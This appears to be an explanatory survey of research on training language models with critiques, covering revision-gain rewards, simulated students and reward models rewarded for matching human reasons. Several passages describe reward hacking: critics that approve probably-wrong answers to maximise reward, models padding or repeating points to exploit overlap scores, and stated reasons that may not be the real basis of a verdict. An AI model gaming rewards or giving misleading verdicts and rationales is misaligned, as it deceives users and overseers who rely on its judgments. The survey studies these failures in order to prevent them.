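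Later tests have found smaller gains. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on their own critiques, keeping only those that reached the right conclusion. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.7 points for one with 14 billion, but by no more than 0.5 points for two smaller models. Training on the models' own correct answers did slightly worse in every case, so the critiques seem to have helped.

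Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a coding agent in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. The agent attempted a task, explained what had gone right or wrong, and then trained only on the explanation. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. Reinforcement learning based on whether attempts succeeded reached 48.0%, only six problems fewer.

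The content of the explanations also affected what the agent learned. When the researchers asked it to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, it later used about 12% less text per attempt, although training did not penalize length. This suggests that a developer can choose what a model learns through the topics its critiques cover.

In all three studies, models wrote the critiques, and most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. Human critiques might work less well, because annotators rarely write out every step of their reasoning. But a model might also learn things from human critiques that it can't learn from its own, especially about writing or research plans. A team that already has human critiques and revised answers can test this by training one copy of a model on the critiques and another on the revisions, then comparing their answers to new prompts.

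## Judging a critique by the revision it produces

If a critique is meant to improve a piece of work, its value is the improvement it causes. Classroom researchers compare drafts for this reason, and some AI researchers now reward critic models for how much their critiques improve the revision. Critics trained this way do lead to better revisions, but they don't reliably learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. They can also be rewarded for improvements the reviser would have made alone.

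### Calculating the gain

A language model revises differently each time, so a project should have it revise the work several times with the same critique. The revision gain is then

gain = average score of the revisions − score of the original.

Suppose a model drafts a notice inviting residents to a meeting about flooding, but the user never said when the meeting is and the notice gives no date. The notice scores 5 out of 10. The model then revises it three times under each of these conditions:

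| Critique | Scores of the revisions | Gain | Gain beyond unaided revision | Share better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model is only told to improve the notice) | 6, 6, 5 | 0.7 | – | 83%, counting a tie as half |
| "Shorten the second paragraph." | 6, 6, 6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100% |
| "The notice doesn't give the date of the meeting." | 9, 9, 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 67% |

The critique about the date has the largest gain, even though one revision scored 3 because the model made up a date. If the critic had added "leave a blank for the user to fill in", that revision might have scored 9 too, for a gain of 4.

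The last column ranks the critiques differently because it counts a slightly better paragraph as much as a repaired notice. Three revisions are also too few to compare two critiques. The third critique's average has a standard error of 2 points, which is larger than its lead over the second. Small samples are less of a problem in training, where the errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers.

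### Critics trained on revisions

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critic models using the share of revisions judged better than the original answer as the reward. The critic models wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer revised it five times for each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the original in both orders, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first.

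They also trained copies of the critics in a more familiar way, on a judge model's preferences between the critiques themselves. For a critic built on Llama 3 8B, revisions had a win rate against the original answers of 76% before training, 73% after training on preferred critiques and 84% after training on revisions. When the answering models revised without a critique, the win rate was also 73%, so the best critic added only about 12 percentage points.

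Human evaluators compared the two trained critics on 200 answers. They preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques only slightly more often (38% to 30%, with the rest ties), but preferred the revisions based on those critiques much more often (48% to 27%). On question answering, they preferred the other critic's critiques but the revision-trained critic's revisions. This reversal involves only 40 answers and could be chance, but it fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that critics trained on preferred critiques wrote thorough analyses with vague suggestions. People may enjoy reading such critiques even if they are less useful to a reviser.

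### Why a helpful critic can give wrong verdicts

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three rewards for training a critic, all based on revisions. The tasks were maths problems, so a program could score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The first reward was the revised answer's score, and the second was the gain over the original answer's score. Both made the critic too cautious. It rarely caused the reviser to abandon a right answer, but it also got few wrong answers corrected. The third reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This critic got more wrong answers corrected, but it was too aggressive, and the reviser was still at risk of abandoning right answers.

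It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects. Every critique of an answer starts from the same original score, so subtracting that score doesn't change which critique does best.

The caution and the aggression may both be good ways to earn the reward. Suppose that a reviser leaves an answer alone if the critic approves it. If the critic calls it wrong, the reviser corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 50% of right ones. These are the critic's expected rewards:

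| Chance that the answer is right | Critic's verdict | Reward for a right final answer | Reward with the bonus for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | "Right" | **0.40** | 0.08 |
| 40% | "Wrong" | 0.38 | **0.22** |
| 70% | "Right" | **0.70** | 0.14 |
| 70% | "Wrong" | 0.44 | **0.16** |

Under the simpler reward, the critic scores higher by approving an answer that is probably wrong, because this reviser would do more harm than good. With the bonus, it scores higher by condemning an answer that is probably right. A critic trained only on revision gain could therefore mislead the people it is supposed to help, since a human judge would take its approval as evidence that the answer is right. Approving a bad answer may be harmless if the only aim is to get the best revision from a weak reviser.

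Xi and colleagues dealt with this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. The second rewards it when the revised answer is right, gives a smaller reward for a correct judgment of the original answer, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers were right 45.7% of the time. Accuracy after revision was 53.9% with a critic trained by an earlier method that rewards only the revision, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The share of correct verdicts rose much more, from 71% to 85%. The researchers didn't report how well the model revised without a critique, so only the comparison between critics fairly measures what the training added.

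The separate first stage may not be essential. With a smaller model, accuracy was 48.6% with both stages and 47.6% without the first, which suggests that rewarding correct verdicts at some point matters more than rewarding them first. Correct verdicts are harder to reward when no program can mark the work. For a research plan, a project could reward the critic for agreeing with an expert's verdict or for telling plans with planted errors from sound ones.

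### Simulated students

It would be slow, and unfair to students, to have them revise thousands of essays using the comments of a half-trained critic. Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, used simulated students instead. In an economics course at the University of Michigan, students had written a letter about the minimum wage and automation, received reviews from three classmates and revised the letter. The researchers used 291 of these cases to train one model to revise like the students and another to write reviews like the classmates'. They then improved the reviewing model as follows:

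1. The model wrote several reviews of each letter.
2. The simulated student revised the letter in response to each review.
3. GPT-4 scored the revisions using the course's marking criteria.
4. The researchers trained the reviewing model to prefer the review that led to the best revision over the one that led to the worst.

The researchers tested the reviewing model with a different simulated student, in case it had learned to exploit the first one. Letters revised using reviews from the best version of the model averaged 80.0 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for the version that only imitated classmates and 77.0 for GPT-4. Most of the lead over GPT-4 therefore came from imitating ordinary students. The remaining 0.6 points are weak evidence that training on revisions helps, because the researchers tested nine versions and six did worse than imitation.

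GPT-4's reviews scored higher for teaching quality than the imitation model's (72.5 against 63.1) but led to worse revisions. One of the teaching criteria favours reviews that don't reveal the exact change to make, so a review can be good for learning but bad for the next draft. Training on revisions also reduced praise, which fits the evidence that praise does little to improve revisions.

The simulated students were not very realistic. In ten letters the researchers checked by hand, real students made an average of 4.5 changes the reviews requested, while the simulated student used for testing made fewer than two. A critic trained on such a simulator may learn to write comments that suit the simulator better than the students.

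Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor this way in *StudentSim*. The tutor comments on a player's bad move, a simulated player chooses another move, and a chess program scores the improvement. Competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the tutor's comments, compared with 75.7% before this training. But the reward also penalized comments that misdescribed the board, which may explain much of that increase. When GPT-5.4 played the student and the reward counted only the new move, the figure was 71.6%, slightly lower than before training. With 74 annotations, that drop could be due to chance. Still, a reward based only on the next move doesn't penalize a false explanation that happens to lead to a good move.

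In a separate test, the simulated players switched to the chess program's recommended move after 91% of the tutoring comments. The researchers counted this as a success without checking how often real players would have switched. If the simulated players are too compliant, a weak comment could look effective.

Another option is to score the critique itself instead of a revision. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on such scores. Scoring critiques directly takes less work, but it brings back the risk of rewarding critiques that only look useful.

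### When the critique doesn't deserve the credit

A strong reviser may fix a fault whether or not the critique mentions it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares a model's revisions with and without a user's feedback. A judge preferred the revision with feedback 42.9% of the time and the one without it 40.6%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, however, the judge preferred it 95.2% of the time. The overall figures barely reflect how valuable the feedback was in those cases.

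The HelpSteer3 project included a similar test. Wang and colleagues trained one model to edit answers using feedback and another on the same edits with the feedback removed. These are the scores on Arena Hard and on AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts:

| Answers | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with feedback | 86.4 | 64.4 |

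Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps on hard tasks but not on easy ones. This is plausible, since a model is more likely to miss the faults in its answer to a hard question. But feedback's lead of 1.9 points on Arena Hard has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the reversal on AlpacaEval could also be chance. The clearest result is the gain of almost ten points on AlpacaEval from editing without feedback. Anyone who compared the original answers only with those edited using feedback would have credited the feedback with a gain of 6.8 points.

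The critique may also contain the answer. If a critic solves a maths problem and writes "The answer is 42", the reviser can copy it, and the revision will improve as much as it can. This is fine if the user only wants the right number. But a critic rewarded for that improvement may learn to solve problems without explaining what is wrong with a solution, and its critiques would then be of little use to a judge who can't check the number.

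Just telling a model that its answer is wrong can be a large hint. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each question, stopping once they answered correctly. One of the tests was GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, so a model could get a perfect score by elimination. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, and 96.5% with detailed feedback, so the details added about ten points. Human critics usually don't know for certain which answers are wrong, so ordinary critiques can't provide the same hint.

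Some of the improvement in a revision may come from steps other than the critique. One test in *EnGRICH* compares direct answers with the output of a procedure that samples several answers, selects among them and then edits, so selection alone could improve the result.

A judge can assign credit more accurately by reading the original, the critique and the revision together. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on whether the critique targeted a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect improved. This reward would give little credit to "Shorten the second paragraph" if the reviser had improved only the opening. But the judge can't tell whether the reviser would have made the same change without the critique, so a project also needs some unaided revisions for comparison.

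### Revisers that don't use good critiques

A low gain can come from the reviser rather than the critique. For example, the HelpSteer3 editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect that its initial training encouraged this. Human editors had kept most of each answer, so a model that copied the original would predict most of the edited text correctly.

The further training that stopped the copying used a reward model that had learned to prefer good edits to both unchanged copies and edits that ignored the feedback. But the Arena Hard score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 64.4 to 62.8, so more editing didn't clearly improve the answers. *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to revise code for educational animations, gives near-copies a reward of zero but penalizes revisions that fail to run. That seems sensible, because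 a revision that breaks the code is worse than no revision.

In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, the feedback model had the correct answers, but the researchers masked them in its comments. The revising models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On difficult competition maths, the best models were still 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback.

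Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test, it classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, and attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. The models' confidence in their first answers didn't predict which errors would persist, and different models kept failing on different questions. Discarding answers a model had already tried reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

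Claude 3.7 is an old model, but tests from 2026 still find problems with revision. *Seq@K* (2026) reports that some models resubmit the same failed code, and that revisions that address all the feedback often fail because they break something that had worked. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), after a command failed, small models wrote the identical command again 19% of the time, mostly because its text was now in their context. The feedback in that study was an error message, but a critique that quotes a faulty sentence also repeats its text, so developers who use small models to revise text should test whether quoting helps.

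Long documents are particularly easy to damage in revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents to add one missing point to a report. The agents succeeded at least 90% of the time, but did worse on 24% to 39% of the points they had already covered. At a rate of 25%, a report that covered 12 points would gain one and get worse on three. When the agents were told only to reflect and revise, they did worse on 9% to 21%. Inconsistent grading by the model that scored the reports may account for some of the damage, but it can't explain why specific feedback led to more of it.

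These agents used models from 2025, and neither better prompts nor a separate revising agent solved the problem. Software could limit the damage by letting the reviser change only the passage the critic marked. That would be a good reason to ask critics of long reports to mark where each fault is, although this limit wouldn't work for faults that affect the whole document.

A reviser can also be too willing to change. *ReCrit* (2026) separates the gain from criticism into wrong answers that the model corrects and right answers that it abandons, and rewards the model for the net benefit. With this training, one small model's average accuracy after criticism on three science tests rose from 38% to 51%, while the next best method reached 42%. Two revisers could both end up with 5 more right answers, one by correcting 6 and spoiling 1, the other by correcting 25 and spoiling 20, but the second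 would be much more dangerous with a bad critic.

### Why students leave feedback unused

In *It'd be useful, but I wouldn't use it*, Winstone, Nash and colleagues (2017) used discussions with university students to identify four barriers to acting on feedback. Students may not understand what the feedback means or is for, may not know how to act on it, may feel unable to do so, or may be unwilling to make the effort.

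Some of these barriers have rough equivalents in models. No model in Jiang and colleagues' study got more than 20% of the answers right on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication, even after ten attempts with feedback. The models may have been able to identify what to fix but not to do the calculation. The model that wrote the flood notice can't give the meeting's date because it doesn't have it. Unwillingness is the hardest barrier to find in a model. Jiang and colleagues call the failure to use feedback "resistance", which describes the model's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

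*The development of student feedback literacy* (Carless and Boud, 2018) argues that students have to learn to use feedback, which involves appreciating its value, judging the quality of work, managing their emotions and taking action. It recommends having students review classmates' work and analyse examples. Managing emotions probably doesn't matter for a model, but models also seem to need to learn to use feedback. A project that spends its whole budget on better critiques may gain less than one that also trains the reviser to use them.

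To find out whether it needs better critics or a better reviser, a project can give the reviser a few dozen critiques that experts have checked. If the revisions are still poor, better critics won't help much. For simple requirements such as an exact length, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a cleaner test that uses the same rules to generate the feedback and check the revision, so the feedback can't be wrong.

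### Training the generator on what critics wrote

Revisions can also improve the model that wrote the original answers. In language-feedback fine-tuning, an early method from Scheurer and colleagues (2023), the model writes several revisions of its answer based on a critique. The developer picks the one that best incorporates the critique and trains the model to write it from the original prompt alone. For the flood notice, the model would learn to leave a blank for a missing date without a critique. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and also trains the model to make better use of feedback.

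Wang and colleagues tried something similar, training the model that had written the first drafts on answers edited by their HelpSteer3 system. The model's Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4, without any feedback when answering. But the system had also chosen the best of several edited drafts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the critique more directly by turning it into rewards for particular words. Suppose a model writes, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and is 503 metres long." A critic replies that the year is right but that 503 metres is only the span of the arch. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole sentence one score, which could make the correct year less likely along with the wrong length. Text2Grad gives "1932" a reward of +1, "503 metres long" a reward of −1 and the other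 words 0. The rewards apply to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, and training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques and marked the good and bad passages. The researchers trained a smaller model to do the same, then used its marks as rewards. On four coding tests, the model trained on these rewards solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% after reinforcement learning with a single score, 62.3% after language-feedback fine-tuning and 61.1% before training. When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its judgment, the average fell to 59.2%. Explanations therefore seem to help in deciding which words to reward, even though the final reward is only a number.

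The marks were often wrong. On a summarization task, GPT-4o had marked as bad only 58% of the tokens that the smaller model penalized. The method still produced better summaries than competing methods, so it can evidently tolerate many mistakes, but those mistakes could discourage good phrases.

Omissions are a more basic problem, because missing words can't receive a reward. In one of the researchers' examples, the critique objects that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the passages marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalizing those phrases doesn't teach the model to mention the fear, but training it on a revised summary that includes the fear would. Language-feedback fine-tuning is therefore probably the better choice when the main fault is an omission.

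## Using human critiques to check the reasons behind a verdict

Training that rewards a generative reward model only for picking the better of two answers also reinforces bad critiques that happen to end in the right pick. In 2026, four research teams used human critiques to reward good reasons as well, and their models usually became better at picking. But a model rewarded for matching human reasons gets no credit for finding a real fault that people missed, and may receive a lower reward for mentioning it.

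### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a user who asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a "count limit 100". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second of two answers, as the human annotators had. The annotators made four points. The first answer left out the product's name, ran over 100 characters and used hashtags, and the second left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 made three of these points. o3-mini made none of them, and preferred the second answer partly for its emoji and for a heading that promised "Under 100 Characters". (The annotators' points are open to dispute too, since the user never said whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words.)

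If training rewards only the verdict, these two critiques get the same reward. Suppose a reward model finds the real reason in 60 of 100 comparisons and guesses in the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so the model is rewarded about 80 times. A quarter of the critiques that training reinforces then have nothing to do with why one answer is better. Guessing is much less of a problem in maths, where the answer could be any number and a guess is rarely right.

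In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3 to measure how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. They judged the critique to be flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. Gemini picked the better answer about 82% of the time, so right verdicts with flawed critiques made up about 21% of all its comparisons.

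"Flawed" here means that the critique didn't match the annotators' main reasons closely enough, so some of these critiques may have given good reasons that the annotators hadn't thought of. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure for the same model on the same dataset. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments on each comparison into one explanation, then judge whether a critique captured its decisive points. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, only 12% came with critiques that failed this test, compared with 59% for one specialized reward model. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 6%, but it had also written the merged explanations and judged the critiques.

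### What happens when training rewards only verdicts

Training on verdicts alone can improve a model's verdicts while making its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. After training, the share of the annotators' reasons that their model's critiques covered fell from 25% to 21%. The share of the model's own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suspect that the model often picked an answer first and then praised it.

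The reasons behind a verdict matter even if a developer uses only the verdicts. A reward model that picks answers for their bullet points will usually be right as long as good answers tend to have bullet points. But another model trained against it can learn to add bullet points to bad answers.

Lai and colleagues saw something like this when they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but the first gave wrong reasons for 40% of its right verdicts and the second for 59%. The model trained with the first improved, while the one trained with the second got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

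Across the reward models the researchers tested, training results correlated at 0.95 with how often a reward model was right for the right reasons, but at only 0.37 with its accuracy. This is limited evidence, because they tested only a handful of reward models, whose accuracy ranged from about 73% to 76%, and the one bad training run could account for much of the difference between the two correlations.

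### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. For each comparison that has a human critique, it works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the decisive points in the human critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. It leaves out nitpicks. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts.
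2. GPT-5 mini picks out the decisive points in the reward model's critique.
3. It counts how many points match. A match has to make the same claim about the same answer, and no point can match twice.
4. It calculates F1 = 2 × matches / (human points + model points).
5. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5.

F1 combines recall, the share of the human points that the model found, with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. If the human critique has two decisive points and the model makes three, including both, recall is 100%, precision is 67% and F1 is 0.8.

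The researchers first tried rewarding recall alone. The model learned to list far too many points, because extra ones weren't penalized, and its benchmark scores fell. If the human critique makes two points, a list of twelve that includes both has perfect recall but an F1 of only 4/14, or 0.29. Even with F1 as the reward, the model eventually learned to repeat the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

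Wrong verdicts get no bonus because their critiques were almost always bad. When the researchers gave the bonus to wrong verdicts too, the model's average accuracy was lower.

### What 49 examples can settle

Before choosing this reward, Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several ways of predicting the labels. Overlap in decisive points with a human critique, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 45 of the 49 labels (92%). When Gemini judged the critiques without a human critique to compare them with, it got 36 right (73%).

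The sample is small, so these results are quite uncertain. The 92% could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, and the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points if we treat the two results as independent. The test is even less useful for choosing between versions of the overlap measure, because the best version, recall over all points including minor ones, got 46 right, only one more than the F1 of the decisive points. The researchers trained with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which got 42 right.

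Most of the critiques in the sample may also have been flawed. GPT-4o mini got only 13 of the 49 labels right when it judged the critiques directly. If it approved every critique, then 36 were flawed, and a judge that rejected them all would have done as well as Gemini. The result is some evidence that a human critique makes a model's critique easier to check, but a project should repeat the test on a few hundred of its own examples.

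In training, the overlap bonus helped modestly. The researchers had human critiques for about 36,000 of 164,000 comparisons, and trained a second model to predict the reward for the rest. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the bonus and its predicted version, and 61.6% without them. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.)

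### Learning which points to look for

A single predicted number can't show a model which point it missed. EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues, predicts the points themselves. A language model first turns each human critique into a list of points. A second model learns to write such a list, with one to five decisive points, from the question and the two answers alone, so it can also do this for comparisons that nobody has critiqued. A third model then compares the reward model's critique with the list and gives each point one of three labels:

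- **Match:** the critique covers the point correctly.
- **Missing:** the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it.
- **Incorrect:** the critique contradicts the point, for example by calling a wrong sum correct.

If m, u and e are the numbers of matching, missing and incorrect points, precision is m / (m + e) and recall is m / (m + u + e). Combining them gives

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

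With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Adding the missing point would raise it to 0.80, and correcting the incorrect one would raise it to 0.89. Deleting the incorrect point would raise it to 0.75, so a model that is unsure about a point may score higher by leaving it out. A right verdict earns 1 plus half of F1, which is 1.33 in this example, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

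False claims about anything that isn't on the list don't lower a critique's score. Precision normally counts everything a critique claims, but here it counts only claims about the listed points. A critique with the right verdict could cover all of those points, invent five more faults and still get a perfect score.

The model showed little sign of exploiting this gap. Li and colleagues also tested it with a stricter measure of overlap with human critiques, one that does lower the score for unmatched claims. Qwen3-4B scored 18.2 when trained with the F1 bonus and 14.5 without it, and its critiques were about as long as those from other methods. The gap could still become a problem in longer training, as repetition did with RM-NLHF. A project could close it by checking a sample of the unlisted claims and penalizing false ones.

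EnGRICH also uses the list as feedback. The reward model judges each pair of answers eight times. If all eight verdicts are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn from them. EnGRICH then gives the model one of its failed critiques and the labelled points, but not the right verdict, and has it judge the pair again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one. Leaving out this step lowered average accuracy by about one point.

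### How much the human critiques helped

Li and colleagues compared the methods on two models, using 60,000 comparisons of which 12,000 had human critiques. These are average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO (described below) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
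| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | **69.2** | **70.3** |

Imitating human critiques made one model worse and the other better, and it is unclear why. In both cases, imitation did worse than rewarding verdicts, but it used only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, while verdict training used all 60,000. RC-GRPO also used only those 12,000, so its scores are respectable. RM-NLHF used all the data and still barely differed from verdict training. Its benefit therefore looks smaller than in its own developers' tests, although researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own.

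EnGRICH scored about three points higher than verdict training on both models. Removing the F1 bonus but keeping the second attempts lowered the averages by 2.3 and 2.2 points, so most of the lead seems to depend on rewarding good reasons.

Much of the gain depends on applying those rewards to comparisons without human critiques. When EnGRICH used only verdicts for these 48,000 comparisons, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.2 and Gemma3-12B averaged 67.4, which for Gemma is no better than verdict training. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of reward in RM-NLHF gave worse results than using verdicts throughout. A project with critiques for only some of its data therefore shouldn't just add a bonus where it has them.

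Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques, using none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. More critiques led to better verdicts and critiques, and even the smaller sets helped. But extra critiques hardly improved the model that labels points as match, missing or incorrect. This suggests that human critiques mainly help teach which points to look for, and that a language model can already check whether a critique covers them.

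In the revision test, EnGRICH led to larger improvements than the other methods, though this may be partly because it selected better answers to edit. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which critics trained with and without the overlap bonus criticized the same two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made only the changes the critique called for. It solved 143 of 164 coding problems with critiques from the critic trained with the bonus, and 135 with critiques from the other. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8, so it is encouraging but could be due to chance.

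### Stricter rewards

In RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, a right verdict with useless reasons still earns 1. R-Align and RC-GRPO give it nothing.

R-Align's reward is 1 if the verdict is right and a judge model finds that the critique captures the decisive points of a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The judge is also told to fail a critique that makes up reasons, which partly addresses the gap in EnGRICH. After training with this reward, Qwen3-14B gave wrong reasons for 29% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 47% after verdict training, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

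But much of R-Align's training data had no human critiques. For those comparisons, Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which answer the dataset labelled as better and asked it to explain why. If the label was wrong, Gemini would have had to invent a justification for it, and training would have rewarded the reward model for agreeing with that justification.

RC-GRPO, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, has a language model split the human critique into separate reasons and match each one to at most one of the reward model's reasons. It then multiplies the verdict reward (1 or 0) by average precision, a measure from search engines that is higher when relevant results come first. For each of the reward model's reasons that matches a human one, the calculation finds the share of reasons up to that point in the list that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human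 reasons. If there are two human reasons and the reward model lists them first and second, the score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If it lists them third and fourth, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.42. Reasons after the last match don't lower the score, so a reward model could still pad the end of its list.

With this reward, one model's coverage of the human reasons rose from 25% to 37%. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after verdict training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 84.6% and 80.3%. The verdict still had to be part of the reward, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

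All four methods check the reasons a model writes, which may not be the reasons for its verdict. A model could choose an answer for its length and then write down the points a human would make. A developer can test for this by editing the answers. If the model says it rejected a recipe for containing almonds, replacing the almonds with flour should make the model less likely to reject it. If the model is just as likely to reject the edited recipe, the almonds probably weren't the real reason.

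### What critics should write if overlap is the reward

Human critics usually write for a reader who can tell which points are important. An overlap reward can't do this unless the critic or a language model marks them. Suppose a user wants a cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy. One answer uses ground almonds and the other is safe. A critic makes three points about the two answers:

- The first answer uses ground almonds.
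- The first answer is too long.
- The second answer gives a clear oven temperature.

If all three points count equally, EnGRICH's formula gives 0.8 to a critique that makes only the last two points and 0.5 to one that mentions only the almonds. If only the almonds count, the first critique scores 0 and the second scores 1, which is clearly better.

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH rely on a language model to work out which points are decisive. RC-GRPO takes into account the order of the model's reasons but treats all the human reasons as equally important. A project could avoid this guesswork by asking critics to rank their points and say which ones would be enough on their own to decide the verdict. None of the four methods uses rankings from critics, so a project would have to test whether rankings help.

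Critics should also write each point separately, say which answer it concerns and give the evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the only extra work is organizing reasons the annotators already have. That is plausible for the format, but ranking the points takes some extra thought.

Vague remarks are a waste of money for this purpose. RC-GRPO's instructions for splitting critiques call for discarding statements such as "The response is perfectly helpful", the kind of sentence HelpSteer3's annotators had to open their critiques with. They also call for discarding statements that conflict with each other, so one annotator's correct objection could be lost because another annotator disagreed.

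### When the model notices more than people do

Overlap rewards work against a model that finds faults people have missed. Suppose the human critique makes one decisive point, the model's verdict is right, and EnGRICH's list contains only the human point. These are the rewards for four critiques, where "hidden fault" means a real and decisive fault that the human critic overlooked:

| The model's critique | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH | RC-GRPO | R-Align |
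|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human point only | 1 + bonus | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One hidden fault, then the human point | 1 + bonus | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 if the judge believes the fault is real |
| Two hidden faults, then the human point | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 if the judge believes both faults are real |
| One hidden fault only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method gives extra reward for naming a hidden fault. RM-NLHF still gives its bonus if the model names one hidden fault, but not if it names two, because F1 is then exactly 0.5. RC-GRPO halves the reward when the model puts a hidden fault first, even if that fault is the more serious problem. EnGRICH does the least harm, but only because it ignores unlisted claims, including false ones.

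Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could penalize good reasons that differ from the reference. They think this is rare because the strongest models' reasons usually agree with the reference. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and strong models may have missed the same faults it did, so their agreement doesn't show that the problem is rare.

The problem is worst for faults that people often miss, which is where scalable oversight most needs help. If people notice a kind of fault only 20% of the time, a model that always reports it will get no credit in four out of five cases. Dropping critics who disagree makes this worse, because it may remove the only human critique that mentions a fault.

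A project can reduce the harm by having experts check a sample of the model's serious claims that match no human point. It can then add the true claims to the human list and penalize the false ones, which RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO do only indirectly and EnGRICH doesn't do at all. This takes more work than comparing two texts automatically, but each fault the experts confirm is an example of one the human critics missed.
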